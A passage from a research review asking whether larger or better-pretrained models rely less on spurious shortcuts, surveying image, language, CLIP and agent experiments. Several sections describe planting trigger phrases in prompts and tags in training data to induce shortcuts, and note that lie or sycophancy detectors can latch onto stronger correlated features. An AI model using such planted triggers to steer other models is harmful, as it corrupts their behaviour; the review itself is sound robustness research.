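The older trend therefore still holds for very small models and models with little pretraining, which tend to be the most easily misled. Among models with extensive pretraining, newer comparisons show little further benefit from size. Extra reasoning at answer time does not reliably help either, since *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found cases where it increased the influence of spurious features.

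## The case that stronger models rely on shortcuts too

A shortcut is a real regularity in the training data, and ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that lowers its average error. On the opposing view, a more capable model therefore has no general reason to avoid shortcuts, and whether it uses one depends on its data and how it is trained and prompted. Extra capacity can even make the problem worse. A large network can memorize the few training examples that the shortcut gets wrong, so it never needs to learn a rule that covers them. A large language model may also pick up patterns from the examples in a prompt more readily than a small one, including patterns the prompt's author did not intend.

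This view predicts that larger models, given the same data, will do no better than smaller ones on counterexamples, even though they do better on ordinary examples.

### Networks large enough to memorize the exceptions

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues varied the size of image models while giving minority groups extra weight in training. They trained ResNet-10 networks with widths from 1 to 96 on CelebA's blond-hair task, where blond men are the rarest group (a wider network computes more features in each layer). The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the group it did worst on in training and 25.6% in testing. The widest networks fitted the training data perfectly and had lower average test error, but their worst-group test error was above 60%.

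The Waterbirds result was similar, though "size" there meant only the number of random projections of features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18. A classifier with 90 projections had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, and still made mistakes on its training images. Among classifiers large enough to fit the training set perfectly, the lowest worst-group error was 42.4%.

In both tasks, the large models did worst on the rarest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, although they had labeled every training example in those groups correctly. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorization: the model fits an example using details that don't help with any other example. Their explanation has five steps:

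1. A small model cannot fit every training example. Mistakes on minority examples are expensive because of the extra weight, so the model needs a rule that works for all groups, and only the core feature provides one.
2. A large model can reach zero training error with either feature, if it memorizes the examples that the feature gets wrong.
3. If it uses the shortcut, it has to memorize the minority examples. If it uses the core feature, it has to memorize every example whose core feature is hard to read, including those in the majority groups.
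4. Training tends to find the solution that needs less memorization. When minority examples are rare and the shortcut is easier to read than the core feature, that solution uses the shortcut.
5. The memorized details are useless on new images, so the model gets new counterexamples wrong.

About 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images are minority examples, in which the background doesn't match the type of bird. If a rule based on the bird itself misclassified 10% of the training images, a model using that rule would have to memorize about 480 images, twice as many as a model using the background.

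Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model. Each example has one core feature, one shortcut feature and many noise features that carry no information about the label. With enough noise features, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. The model can then add a multiple of one example's noise vector to its weights, which changes its prediction for that example and for almost nothing else. Each such addition makes the weight vector longer. When a model can fit all its training data, training without a penalty on large weights leads to the direction of the shortest vector that classifies every example with a fixed margin:

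$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y^{(i)}(w \cdot x^{(i)}) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every example } i.$$

Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $n_{\min}$ the number of minority examples, and $\sigma^2$ the approximate squared length of a noise vector. If the core feature is noisy enough and the shortcut clean enough, there are positive constants $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \gamma_3$ such that

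$$\|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}.$$

The first bound applies to the best model that ignores the core feature, and the second to every model that ignores the shortcut. The vector length needed to use the shortcut grows with the number of minority examples, while the length needed to use the core feature grows with the size of the whole training set. When minority examples are rare enough, the shortest vector relies on the shortcut. Giving minority examples extra weight doesn't change which vector is shortest, so reweighting has no effect in this setting.

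In the full theorem, a sufficiently large model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group, while a reweighted model with no noise features can keep that error below a quarter. The theorem assumes that at most one in 2,001 training examples is a minority example, whereas in Waterbirds about one in 20 is. The proof therefore shows that the mechanism is possible, but evidence that it operates in real image models has to come from experiments.

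If large models rely on the shortcut because minority examples are easy to memorize, then removing majority examples should reduce that reliance. Sagawa and colleagues discarded majority images at random until every group was as small as the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training data and 4.6% of Waterbirds. Larger models then did better on the worst group as well as on average, which supports the explanation well. On CelebA, a large network trained on the reduced data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the narrowest network trained on all the data. A strong penalty on large weights, which stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly, also lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models. With that penalty, increasing model size seemed to lower worst-group error on Waterbirds but still raised it on CelebA.

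However, size did harm in these experiments only by undoing the benefit that small models got from extra weight on minority groups. Without that weighting, models of every size did badly, with worst-group errors above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't reweight for it, so gains nothing by choosing a smaller model. A bigger network can have more room to memorize, better features, or both, so the results are also compatible with Pham and colleagues' finding that size helps when it brings better pretraining. The larger models here did not have better pretraining.

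### Shortcuts planted in a prompt

Through in-context learning, language models can pick up a task from a few labeled examples in a prompt, with no change to their parameters. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested whether models also pick up shortcuts this way. In a sentiment task, they added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the end of every prompt example that had one particular label, such as "positive". A model could then learn from the prompt to label reviews by their sentiment or by whether the trigger was present.

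They added the trigger to reviews with the opposite label and measured how far accuracy fell from its ordinary level. A model that followed the trigger would get these reviews wrong. To check that the trigger was not simply confusing the model, they also put it only in the prompt, which changed accuracy by at most 6.4 points, and only in the test reviews, which changed it by less than 4 points.

They tested two sizes of GPT-2 and four of OPT, both older families of openly available models. The table averages their results over two sets of film reviews and one of product reviews. Accuracy is in percent and the drops are in percentage points:

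| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Drop with word trigger | Drop with sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 51.1 | 1.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 62.3 | 33.7 | 50.2 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 87.8 | 9.9 | 29.7 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 85.3 | 6.1 | 34.4 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 90.0 | 8.8 | 31.0 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 93.3 | 20.2 | 33.2 |

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. Their main example is GPT-2, where the average drop in accuracy with the word trigger rose from 1.0 to 33.7 points as model size increased. But GPT-2 base was barely better than guessing on ordinary reviews, so it had almost no accuracy above chance to lose. A trigger could still push its accuracy below 50% by steering its answers, and the sentence trigger did so on product reviews, where accuracy fell 42.5 points to about 10%. The smaller model could therefore follow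 a shortcut, and its tiny drop with the word trigger is poor evidence that small models resist them.

The OPT results are a better test, because all four models could do the task. With the word trigger, the drop in accuracy shows no upward trend across the three smaller models, and the increase comes entirely from the largest. With the sentence trigger, the drop barely changes with model size. On product reviews, the largest model lost the least, at 34.6 points, while the others lost between 49 and 59. A larger drop can also reflect a higher starting point. After the sentence trigger, the largest OPT model still got about 60% of reviews right, compared with 58% for the smallest.

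Tang and colleagues say that the trend also holds for information extraction, where a model has to copy out a film's director or a departure date. But in their OPT results, the largest model lost less accuracy than the smallest with both triggers on both datasets. With the word trigger on film directors, for example, the smallest model lost 15.6 points and the largest lost 6.6. Comparing model families doesn't support their claim either, since GPT-2 large has fewer parameters than any of the OPT models but lost more accuracy than all of them on the sentiment tasks.

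The experiment shows that larger models can also pick up planted shortcuts, but not that they generally rely on shortcuts more than smaller models do. A single example can be enough to plant one. In prompts with eight examples, a trigger in one example hurt performance more than a trigger in four. Writing the examples in the style of the Bible or Shakespeare also worked as a trigger, and this is a more realistic way for a shortcut to get into a prompt by accident.

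Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, list several studies in which larger models relied on shortcuts as much as smaller ones, or more. They suggest, plausibly, that larger models are better at learning new connections between inputs and labels from a prompt, including connections the prompt's writer did not intend. A small model may miss the shortcut because it learns little from the examples in general.

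Song and colleagues also discuss shortcuts that come from pretraining rather than the prompt. One of their examples is a test of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, on ciphers that shift every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. It scored at least 50% for the three most common shifts and below 3% for all the others, though the procedure is the same for each. The test did not compare models of different sizes, but it shows a strong model doing well on the common cases without having learned the general rule.

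### A 530-billion-parameter model on HANS

In 2022, Microsoft and NVIDIA tested MT-NLG, one of the largest language models of the time, on the word-overlap counterexamples in HANS. MT-NLG has 530 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as BERT large. They prompted it with solved HANS examples instead of fine-tuning it on MNLI, and took those examples from different sentence templates than the one under test.

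Size clearly mattered. A version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters never did significantly better than chance, however many examples it saw, while MT-NLG reached 70.2% with two examples. But MT-NLG also followed the overlap shortcuts by default, and its developers had to correct for its general tendency to favor one answer. With 32 examples and that correction, its accuracy on individual templates ranged from 99.3% down to 26.2%. Averaging the five templates of each kind gives this picture, in percent:

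| Heuristic | Shortcut gives the right answer | Shortcut gives the wrong answer | Range where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 63.8 | 97.5 | 94.7–99.3 |
| Subsequence | 84.0 | 60.9 | 26.2–79.8 |
| Constituent | 76.1 | 70.3 | 55.9–80.6 |

When the hypothesis reordered the premise's words and did not follow from it, MT-NLG almost always recognized this, while BERT fine-tuned on MNLI did so only 16% of the time. But MT-NLG also too often rejected reordered hypotheses that did follow. It got fewer than half right on one template where the hypothesis drops part of a conjunction, as in "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors", which entails "The secretaries saw the actors".

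When the hypothesis repeated part of the premise word for word, the errors were in the opposite direction. The 26.2% comes from pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary". These sentences can mislead human readers too, because the first few words look like a complete statement. Still, the overall pattern suggests that MT-NLG partly relied on how closely the hypothesis matched the premise, accepting exact matches and rejecting looser ones. It had largely stopped using the crudest version of the shortcut but still used this subtler one.

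The average over all 30 templates was about 75%, slightly below the 77.1% that Tu and colleagues reported for RoBERTa large, a far smaller model fine-tuned on MNLI. The methods are too different for a fair ranking, but the much larger model still had the problem. When Microsoft and NVIDIA let prompts include examples from the template under test, accuracy rose substantially as they added more. With only dissimilar examples, most versions got worse as the prompt grew, and only the largest and most thoroughly trained could benefit. This supports the part of the opposing view in which the data is to blame, since even a very large model did best when its examples already covered the difficult cases.

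### Large image models on unusual backgrounds

More recent work on images has concentrated on CLIP, a type of model that learns from pictures and their captions. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. It is not trained on the Waterbirds training set, so it cannot learn that dataset's artificial link between birds and backgrounds, but it shows the same weakness. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that a CLIP model trained on 400 million captioned images recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% of those on land. A related model trained on far fewer images was less sensitive to the background.

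Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a larger test from natural photographs. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, covers 45 kinds of animal. For each kind, they labeled the backgrounds and kept one on which a particular CLIP model did well and one on which it did badly. For example, that model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass. They then tested other models on the same photographs. These are the results for Vision Transformers of increasing size, all trained on a dataset of about two billion captioned images called LAION-2B:

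| Model | Usual background (%) | Unusual background (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7 | 73.1 | 12.6 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8 | 73.3 | 13.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |

Larger CLIP models are more accurate on unusual backgrounds, but this looks like general improvement and not a special resistance to the shortcut. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, which would count against the view that stronger models rely on shortcuts too. From the smallest model in their table to the largest, the drop in accuracy from usual to unusual backgrounds did shrink by almost half. But errors fell by 54% on usual backgrounds and by 51% on unusual ones. Errors also fell by a greater share on usual backgrounds for each of the four other training datasets on which they tested both ViT-B/16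 and a larger model, though the difference was sometimes slight.

The training data made a clearer difference. For ViT-L/14, moving from LAION's 400-million-image collection to its two-billion-image one reduced the drop only from 17.6 to 16.0 points, while training on more carefully filtered collections reduced it to about 10. Models trained on ImageNet were also less affected by these photographs than CLIP models were. That comparison is somewhat unfair to CLIP, because Wang and colleagues chose the photographs to mislead a CLIP model, but it fits the idea that models learn the shortcuts in their own data.

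A harder objection is that the drop may not measure reliance on backgrounds at all. Two photographs of a flamingo on different backgrounds usually also differ in pose, distance and lighting. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that backgrounds alone cannot explain the drops on CounterAnimal. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to measure how much of the drop backgrounds explain. They grouped similar parts of an image, hid each group from the model in turn, and recorded how much the match between the image and the predicted label weakened. If the match weakened most when they hid parts outside the animal, they counted the error as caused by the background.

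One CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of CounterAnimal's easy photographs and 46.6% of its hard ones, but by this measure the background drove only 6% to 7% of the errors in either set. That is about 2 background errors per 100 easy photographs and 3.4 per 100 hard ones, so the background accounts for only a small part of the difference in error rates. In most of the errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The method also revealed reliance on the background that accuracy can't detect, because the answers were correct. For example, the model identified a water bird from the surrounding water.

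Agarwal and colleagues then built their own test, COVAR, using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 kinds of background. They tested 18 models from the CLIP family. The table shows three pairs, each trained on the same data. The last column multiplies the overall error rate by the background-driven share:

| Training data | Model | Accuracy (%) | Background-driven share of errors (%) | Background errors per 100 images |
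|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's dataset | ViT-B/16 | 52.2 | 15.6 | 7.5 |
| OpenAI's dataset | ViT-L/14 | 56.5 | 17.1 | 7.4 |
| DataComp-1B | ViT-B/16 | 55.7 | 14.2 | 6.3 |
| DataComp-1B | ViT-L/14 | 62.2 | 15.7 | 5.9 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-L/14 | 59.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6 | 17.8 | 6.8 |

The larger models made fewer errors overall but about the same number of errors caused by the background. This is some of the best evidence for the opposing view, that stronger models rely on shortcuts too.

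However, the method may miss many of the errors that backgrounds cause. Changing the backgrounds lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 by 23.8 points on average, but the method attributes only 7.5 errors per 100 images to the background. Either the editing also damaged the objects, or backgrounds cause errors that the method does not detect. The comparison between model sizes should still hold unless the method misses more of these errors in small models than in large ones.

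These models also differ in more than size. DataComp's ViT-B/32 divides an image into coarser patches than its ViT-B/16. The two were equally accurate, but the background-driven share was 23.6% for ViT-B/32 and 14.2% for ViT-B/16. When Agarwal and colleagues made the objects smaller, the shares rose to 50.7% and 30.5%. A model may sometimes rely on the background simply because it can't pick up enough detail in the object.

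*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) extends the comparison to 26 pairs of smaller and larger models. The larger model was more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of them, with an average gain of 2.63%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell by 0.56% on average, and the larger model did worse in 16 pairs. On UrbanCars, a synthetic test in which both the background and a nearby object can mislead the model, worst-group accuracy fell by 4.22% on average. But it rose in 12 pairs and fell in 13, so some large losses must account for much of that average. The results suggest that making models larger doesn't reliably reduce their reliance on shortcuts, but they are much weaker evidence that it increases that reliance.

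The same paper found that more training data helped on all three tests, including UrbanCars, whereas Wang and colleagues had found that more data alone did little. The two studies use different measures. The largest datasets are also often among the most carefully filtered, so it is hard to separate the effect of quantity from that of quality.

Language models that accept images also rely on shortcuts. *SpurLens* (2025) ranks images by whether they contain the things that usually accompany an object. Models often missed the object when those things were absent, and reported seeing it in images that contained those things but not the object.

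### Reasoning and tool use

Training a model to reason in steps could in principle reduce its reliance on shortcuts, because the model has a way to work out the answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) tested this with artificial arithmetic problems and worked solutions. For certain values of one number in the problem, that number was directly linked to the solution, which offered an easier route to it. Throughout training, models skipped reasoning steps more often on those problems than on the test set as a whole, even though they had seen the full procedure. Toy arithmetic is far from the reasoning of current commercial models, but it lets experimenters know exactly where the shortcut is.

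*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior, to decide when to search the web and when to run code. The experimenters added a tag resembling a web index number to some of the factual training questions, where searching is useful. They then added the same tag to math problems, where searching is not useful, and changed nothing else. The agent's measured rate of unnecessary searching rose by 39.2 on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and by 19.9 on a harder set.

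The reverse experiment mostly failed to teach the agent a shortcut. The experimenters planted tags associated with code in the math training problems and tested the agent on factual questions. Its unnecessary use of code barely changed on one set of questions and rose by at most 3.8 on another. The planted tag was equally unbalanced across the training data in both experiments, so this imbalance alone cannot explain why the agent learned one shortcut and almost entirely ignored the other.

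## What decides whether a model uses a shortcut

Much of the disagreement between the two views arises because their experiments differ in how many counterexamples the models saw, how easily the models could detect each feature, what the training rewarded and how the researchers measured reliance.

### The supply of counterexamples

Tu and colleagues tested whether pretraining protects a model by itself or only helps it learn from counterexamples. They sorted MNLI's non-entailment pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. Then they removed pairs from the top of the list and fine-tuned models on the rest. The top 727 pairs have complete overlap and are the ones that most resemble the counterexamples in HANS.

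Removing more counterexample pairs from the training data lowered accuracy on HANS. With 6.4% of the training data gone, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50%, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa large did slightly better than the rest. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop. Pretraining had helped the models learn from rare counterexamples, but they still needed those examples in the training data.

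However, 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, so most of the removed pairs had only partial overlap, and the result doesn't show how much the 727 matter on their own. A smaller experiment on paraphrases better isolates the strict counterexamples. BERT base, trained jointly on QQP and several other datasets, scored 45.9% on PAWS. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 non-paraphrase pairs with identical words (0.06% of QQP), the score fell to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs instead lowered it only to 44.3%.

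The kind of counterexample matters as well as the number. About 85% of the 727 pairs contradict only the broadest heuristic, lexical overlap, and models did best on that part of HANS. BERT base scored 75.8% on lexical overlap, 59.1% on constituents and 52.7% on subsequences. RoBERTa base, with ten times the pretraining text, scored 88.5%, 70.0% and 63.9%. More pretraining raised all three scores, but the models were still weakest where MNLI has the fewest counterexamples.

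### How easy each feature is to detect

Some models need many counterexamples and others need almost none. Sagawa and colleagues built a simulation in 2020 to study one reason for this. Each artificial example has a label $y$ and a cue $a$, both either 1 or −1, and the model sees 100 noisy readings of each:

$$x_{\text{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mathbf{1}, \sigma^2_{\text{core}} I), \qquad x_{\text{shortcut}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(a\mathbf{1}, \sigma^2_{\text{shortcut}} I).$$

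The simulation has two adjustable parameters. The majority fraction is the share of examples in which the shortcut matches the label. The noise ratio, $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}/\sigma^2_{\text{shortcut}}$, is high when the shortcut is easier to read than the core feature. With 3,000 training examples, a majority fraction of 90% and a noise ratio of 100, the simulation reproduced the image results. Training gave minority groups extra weight. A model too small to fit all its training data had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the worst-group error of very large models leveled off at around 55%.

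These settings favor the shortcut because a model that can memorize exceptions has fewer to memorize if it uses it. By a rough count, averaging the 100 core readings leaves enough noise to mislabel about 16% of the 3,000 examples, or 476. Averaging the shortcut readings almost always identifies the cue correctly, so a rule based on that average fails only on the 300 minority examples.

Lowering either the majority fraction or the noise ratio far enough reverses the effect of size. At a majority fraction of 50%, a shortcut rule would leave 1,500 exceptions, and Sagawa and colleagues found that large models had lower worst-group error than all the small ones. At a noise ratio of 1, both features are equally hard to read and the shortcut rule would leave about 680 exceptions. Small models did better than large ones only at ratios of about 1 or more. Counting exceptions would put the crossover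 nearer to 2, so the count is only an approximation, partly because a real model can combine the two features. Larger models also did better when the experimenters replaced the shortcut's signal with pure noise.

Nobody sets the noise levels in a real language model, so *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) used a feature's minimum description length (MDL) to estimate how easily a model can detect it. MDL is the length of the message needed to transmit the feature's value for every sentence in a dataset, using a classifier to compress the message. If the classifier learns the feature from a few examples, it can predict most of the remaining values and the message is short. Dividing the shortcut's MDL by the core feature's MDL gives the relative extractability of the core feature. A value above 1 means that the core feature is easier to detect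 than the shortcut.

The first experiments used sequences of ten numbers, where the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, a small network stopped making errors once counterexamples made up 0.1% of its 200,000 training sequences. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, its minimum description length was about a thousand times the shortcut's, and the network kept following the shortcut even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

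Next, they fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 combinations of a core feature and a shortcut. In one, the core feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both, while the same sentence with "wounds" is a counterexample. For each combination, they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples that gave nearly perfect performance. This share tended to be smaller when the core feature was easier to detect relative to the shortcut, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. T5 could learn to use the core feature without any counterexamples when it was easier to detect than the shortcut.

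This helps explain why BERT failed on HANS even though it seemed to have the necessary grammatical information. Earlier work recovered who did what to whom from BERT's representations more than 90% of the time, but shared words are probably much easier to detect. Lovering and colleagues found only correlations, and they note that they did not establish that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Testing this would require changing how extractable a feature is and seeing whether the model's behavior changes.

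Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, came closer to such a test by varying the amount of pretraining. They pretrained RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public RoBERTa base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion. Their test set, MSGS (the Mixed Signals Generalization Set), has 20 tasks that each pair a grammatical feature with a surface feature. In one task's training sentences, for example, the main verb ends in "-ing" exactly when the sentence contains "the". In the test sentences, the two features no longer occur together, so the model's answers show which one it learned.

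Most of the models could learn either kind of feature when it was the only one that predicted the label. The main exceptions were models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words, which struggled with two of the four grammatical features, and Warstadt and colleagues excluded the cases where a model failed this check. With both features available and no counterexamples, only RoBERTa base showed a consistent tendency to prefer grammar, and it still often chose the surface feature. The other models generally preferred the surface feature. The experimenters then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples:

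| Pretraining text | Counterexamples at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | Never completed the switch, even with 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million words | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion words | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion words | Partway through the switch with none |

This is strong evidence that pretraining does more than make the core feature detectable. A model can learn to detect a feature from relatively little text but need far more before it prefers that feature to a shortcut. The experimenters also chose a suitable model size for each amount of text, so the amount of text may not explain the whole effect. The choice of shortcut mattered too, as the models rarely preferred sentence length to grammar but strongly preferred capitalization to grammar.

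Larger models can sometimes avoid a shortcut with hardly any counterexamples. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, fine-tuned OPT models of 125 million to 30 billion parameters on 16 examples from MNLI. A random sample that small would include one of Tu and colleagues' 727 strict counterexamples less than one time in twenty. In most runs, the three largest models still did at least as well on the word-overlap part of HANS as on ordinary examples. But 16 examples also provide little evidence for the shortcut, and these results came from choosing the version of each model that did best on HANS. With more training examples, the largest models improved on HANS, while the smallest improved on ordinary examples but still did poorly on HANS.

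The most systematic recent comparison is *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a 2026 online report on 37 features of text, including the language of a passage, whether it contains code and whether it makes false claims. The experimenter fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on pairs of features that always occurred together. For example, after learning to separate Spanish code from English prose, the model classified Spanish prose and English code by language.

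A single strength score for each feature, much like a chess rating, predicted which of two features would win. When one pair was left out and the scores were calculated from the rest, the scores predicted that pair's winner 92.4% of the time. Language and "leetspeak" (spelling with digits for letters) were among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy and harmfulness were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn a stronger feature that happens to accompany lies in its training data.

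The ranking changed only moderately with model size. Its correlation was 0.92 with the ranking from an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family and 0.82 with the ranking from a 32-billion-parameter one. This is consistent with the finding that size brings little further benefit among models with extensive pretraining, though a 27-billion-parameter model gave more weight to harmfulness. The experiments relied heavily on automated research tools, and their author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right.

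The same project found that the number of counterexamples matters, not their share of the data. In Sagawa and colleagues' theory, the share is important because a model that uses a noisy core feature must memorize more with every additional majority example. If a pretrained model can detect the core feature reliably, additional majority examples add nothing to memorize, which may explain why only the number mattered in this project. Adding an extra category of counterexamples, such as English code labeled as code, taught the model to classify the remaining category correctly for only 69% of feature pairs, and usually failed when the shortcut was much stronger than the intended feature.

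### What the training rewards

In Sagawa and colleagues' image experiments, the apparent harm from larger models depended on giving minority groups extra weight in training. Pham and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds experiment, again varying model size through the number of random projections, but minimized the ordinary average loss. Worst-group error then fell as models grew and leveled off at around 50%.

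Comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning can mislead when the models differ in size. Some researchers have argued that prompting avoids the shortcuts that fine-tuning is thought to teach, but Mosbach and colleagues point out that most comparisons had set very large prompted models against much smaller fine-tuned ones. In their own tests with examples from RTE, a small inference dataset, a prompted 30-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on HANS than a fine-tuned 125-million-parameter one. When the models were the same size, fine-tuning scored 12 points higher at 6.7 billion parameters and 11 points higher at 13 billion, and the two methods differed by at most 3 points at every other size.

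The choice of when to stop fine-tuning also had a large effect. When Mosbach and colleagues chose the version of each model with the best ordinary accuracy, only the largest models did well on HANS, but smaller ones could also do well when they chose by HANS accuracy instead. Fifty HANS examples were enough to identify a good version, so a developer who knows the shortcut would need little extra data to make this choice.

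Commercial language models also go through post-training, in which developers train them on demonstrations or on preferences between answers. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good answers, with DPO and KTO, which learn from preferences. They used Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and planted irrelevant patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data. In one dataset, for instance, correct answers contained a date and incorrect ones did not.

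Shuieh and colleagues found that the two preference methods did better on mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on most questions about a document, often scoring 40% to 48% against 30% to 34% for the preference methods. The effect of model size was inconclusive. More contaminated data did not always lower accuracy, and sometimes raised it for supervised fine-tuning on one of the mathematics tasks. But a method can score higher at both levels of contamination because it suits the task, and the study had no uncontaminated data for comparison. Its results are therefore better evidence about which method suits which task than about which one resists shortcuts.

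The feature-strength experiments measured the choice between features more directly, but on fewer pairs. When one feature was clearly stronger, models trained with DPO or supervised fine-tuning followed it, as did reward models (which score answers during training). When two features always occur together, a model can satisfy any of these objectives using either one, so there's little reason to expect a change of objective to help.

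Telling the model what to look for does provide new information. In the same project, a fine-tuning prompt that described the intended feature usually moved the model toward it. The prompt barely affected linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found that a related instruction also helped models that had finished training. Asking vision-language models to describe possible misleading features before answering raised GPT-4o's accuracy on images with such features from 42.9% to 58.1%, and Llama 3.2's from 29.8% to 52.5%. Accuracy on images without them changed by less than 2 percentage points.

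### Measures that disagree

Even with identical training, two models can change places depending on how researchers measure reliance. Suppose a model is right with probability $p$ when an input contains no cue. When there is a cue, the model follows it a fraction $q$ of the time and otherwise answers as it would have without it. Then:

$$\text{accuracy on counterexamples} = (1-q)\,p,$$
$$\text{drop caused by a misleading cue} = p - (1-q)\,p = qp,$$
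$$\text{gap between groups} = \big[q + (1-q)\,p\big] - (1-q)\,p = q.$$

The gap here is accuracy where the cue is right minus accuracy where it is wrong. Now take a weak model that follows the cue half the time and a strong one that follows it 40% of the time:

| | Weak model | Strong model | Which looks less reliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no cue ($p$) | 60% | 95% | |
| Accuracy when the cue is right | 80% | 97% | |
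| Accuracy on counterexamples | 30% | 57% | Strong |
| Drop caused by a misleading cue | 30 points | 38 points | Weak |
| Gap between groups ($q$) | 50 points | 40 points | Strong |

The strong model follows the cue less often than the weak model but loses more accuracy, because it had more correct answers to lose. Tang and colleagues' comparison of planted triggers has this problem. Accuracy on counterexamples can mislead in the opposite direction. If the strong model followed the cue 60% of the time, it would still get 38% of the counterexamples right and look better than the weak model, even though it relied on the cue more.

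Real models can also be more accurate than others on misleading images and still show a larger drop in accuracy on them. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 42.9% on misleading images, slightly above the 41.8% scored by Qwen2.5, a much smaller model with 7 billion parameters. But on images without the misleading features, GPT-4o scored 80.5% and Qwen2.5 scored 70.2%, so GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by 38 points on the misleading images and Qwen2.5's by 28.

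Some conflicting claims about MNLI may have the same cause. Pham and colleagues found that larger pretrained models had lower worst-group error. *AGRO* (2022) also reports that size and better pretraining raised worst-group accuracy, but average accuracy rose by the same amount, so the gap did not change. The stronger models made fewer mistakes on the worst group, but it isn't clear that they relied less on the shortcut.

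The gap is the best of these measures in the simple model above, but it has weaknesses in practice. Counterexamples may be harder for reasons unrelated to the cue, which widens the gap. A model that guesses at random has no gap. The safest comparison is to test the same inputs with a helpful cue, a misleading cue and no cue, and to report all three accuracies.

### When a weak teacher relies on the shortcut more

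Suppose a weak teacher and its prospective student both trained on the same true labels. The teacher should be expected to rely more on a shortcut under these conditions:

- The shortcut is easy for both models to detect, but only the student's pretraining has made the core feature comparably easy. If the core feature is hard for both, as it seems to be in PAWS, the student may have little advantage.
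- The training data contains enough counterexamples for the student to learn from but too few for the teacher. In MSGS, 30 among 10,000 sentences were enough for models pretrained on a billion words but not for those pretrained on 10 million. With 100, both usually learned the grammatical feature.
- Training minimizes the average loss, and the developer stops it when ordinary accuracy levels off. If the developer gives minority groups extra weight, a small teacher may rely on the shortcut less than a large student that can memorize the exceptions.

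A large difference in pretraining makes the first two conditions more likely. If both models have extensive pretraining, a difference in size alone is a poor reason to expect the teacher to be much worse.

In weak-to-strong training, however, when the teacher mislabels a counterexample because of the shortcut, the student sees another example that supports the shortcut. If the teacher mislabeled all 30 of those sentences this way, the student would have 30 more examples supporting the shortcut and no counterexamples.

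## The case that strong students outgrow a weak teacher's shortcuts

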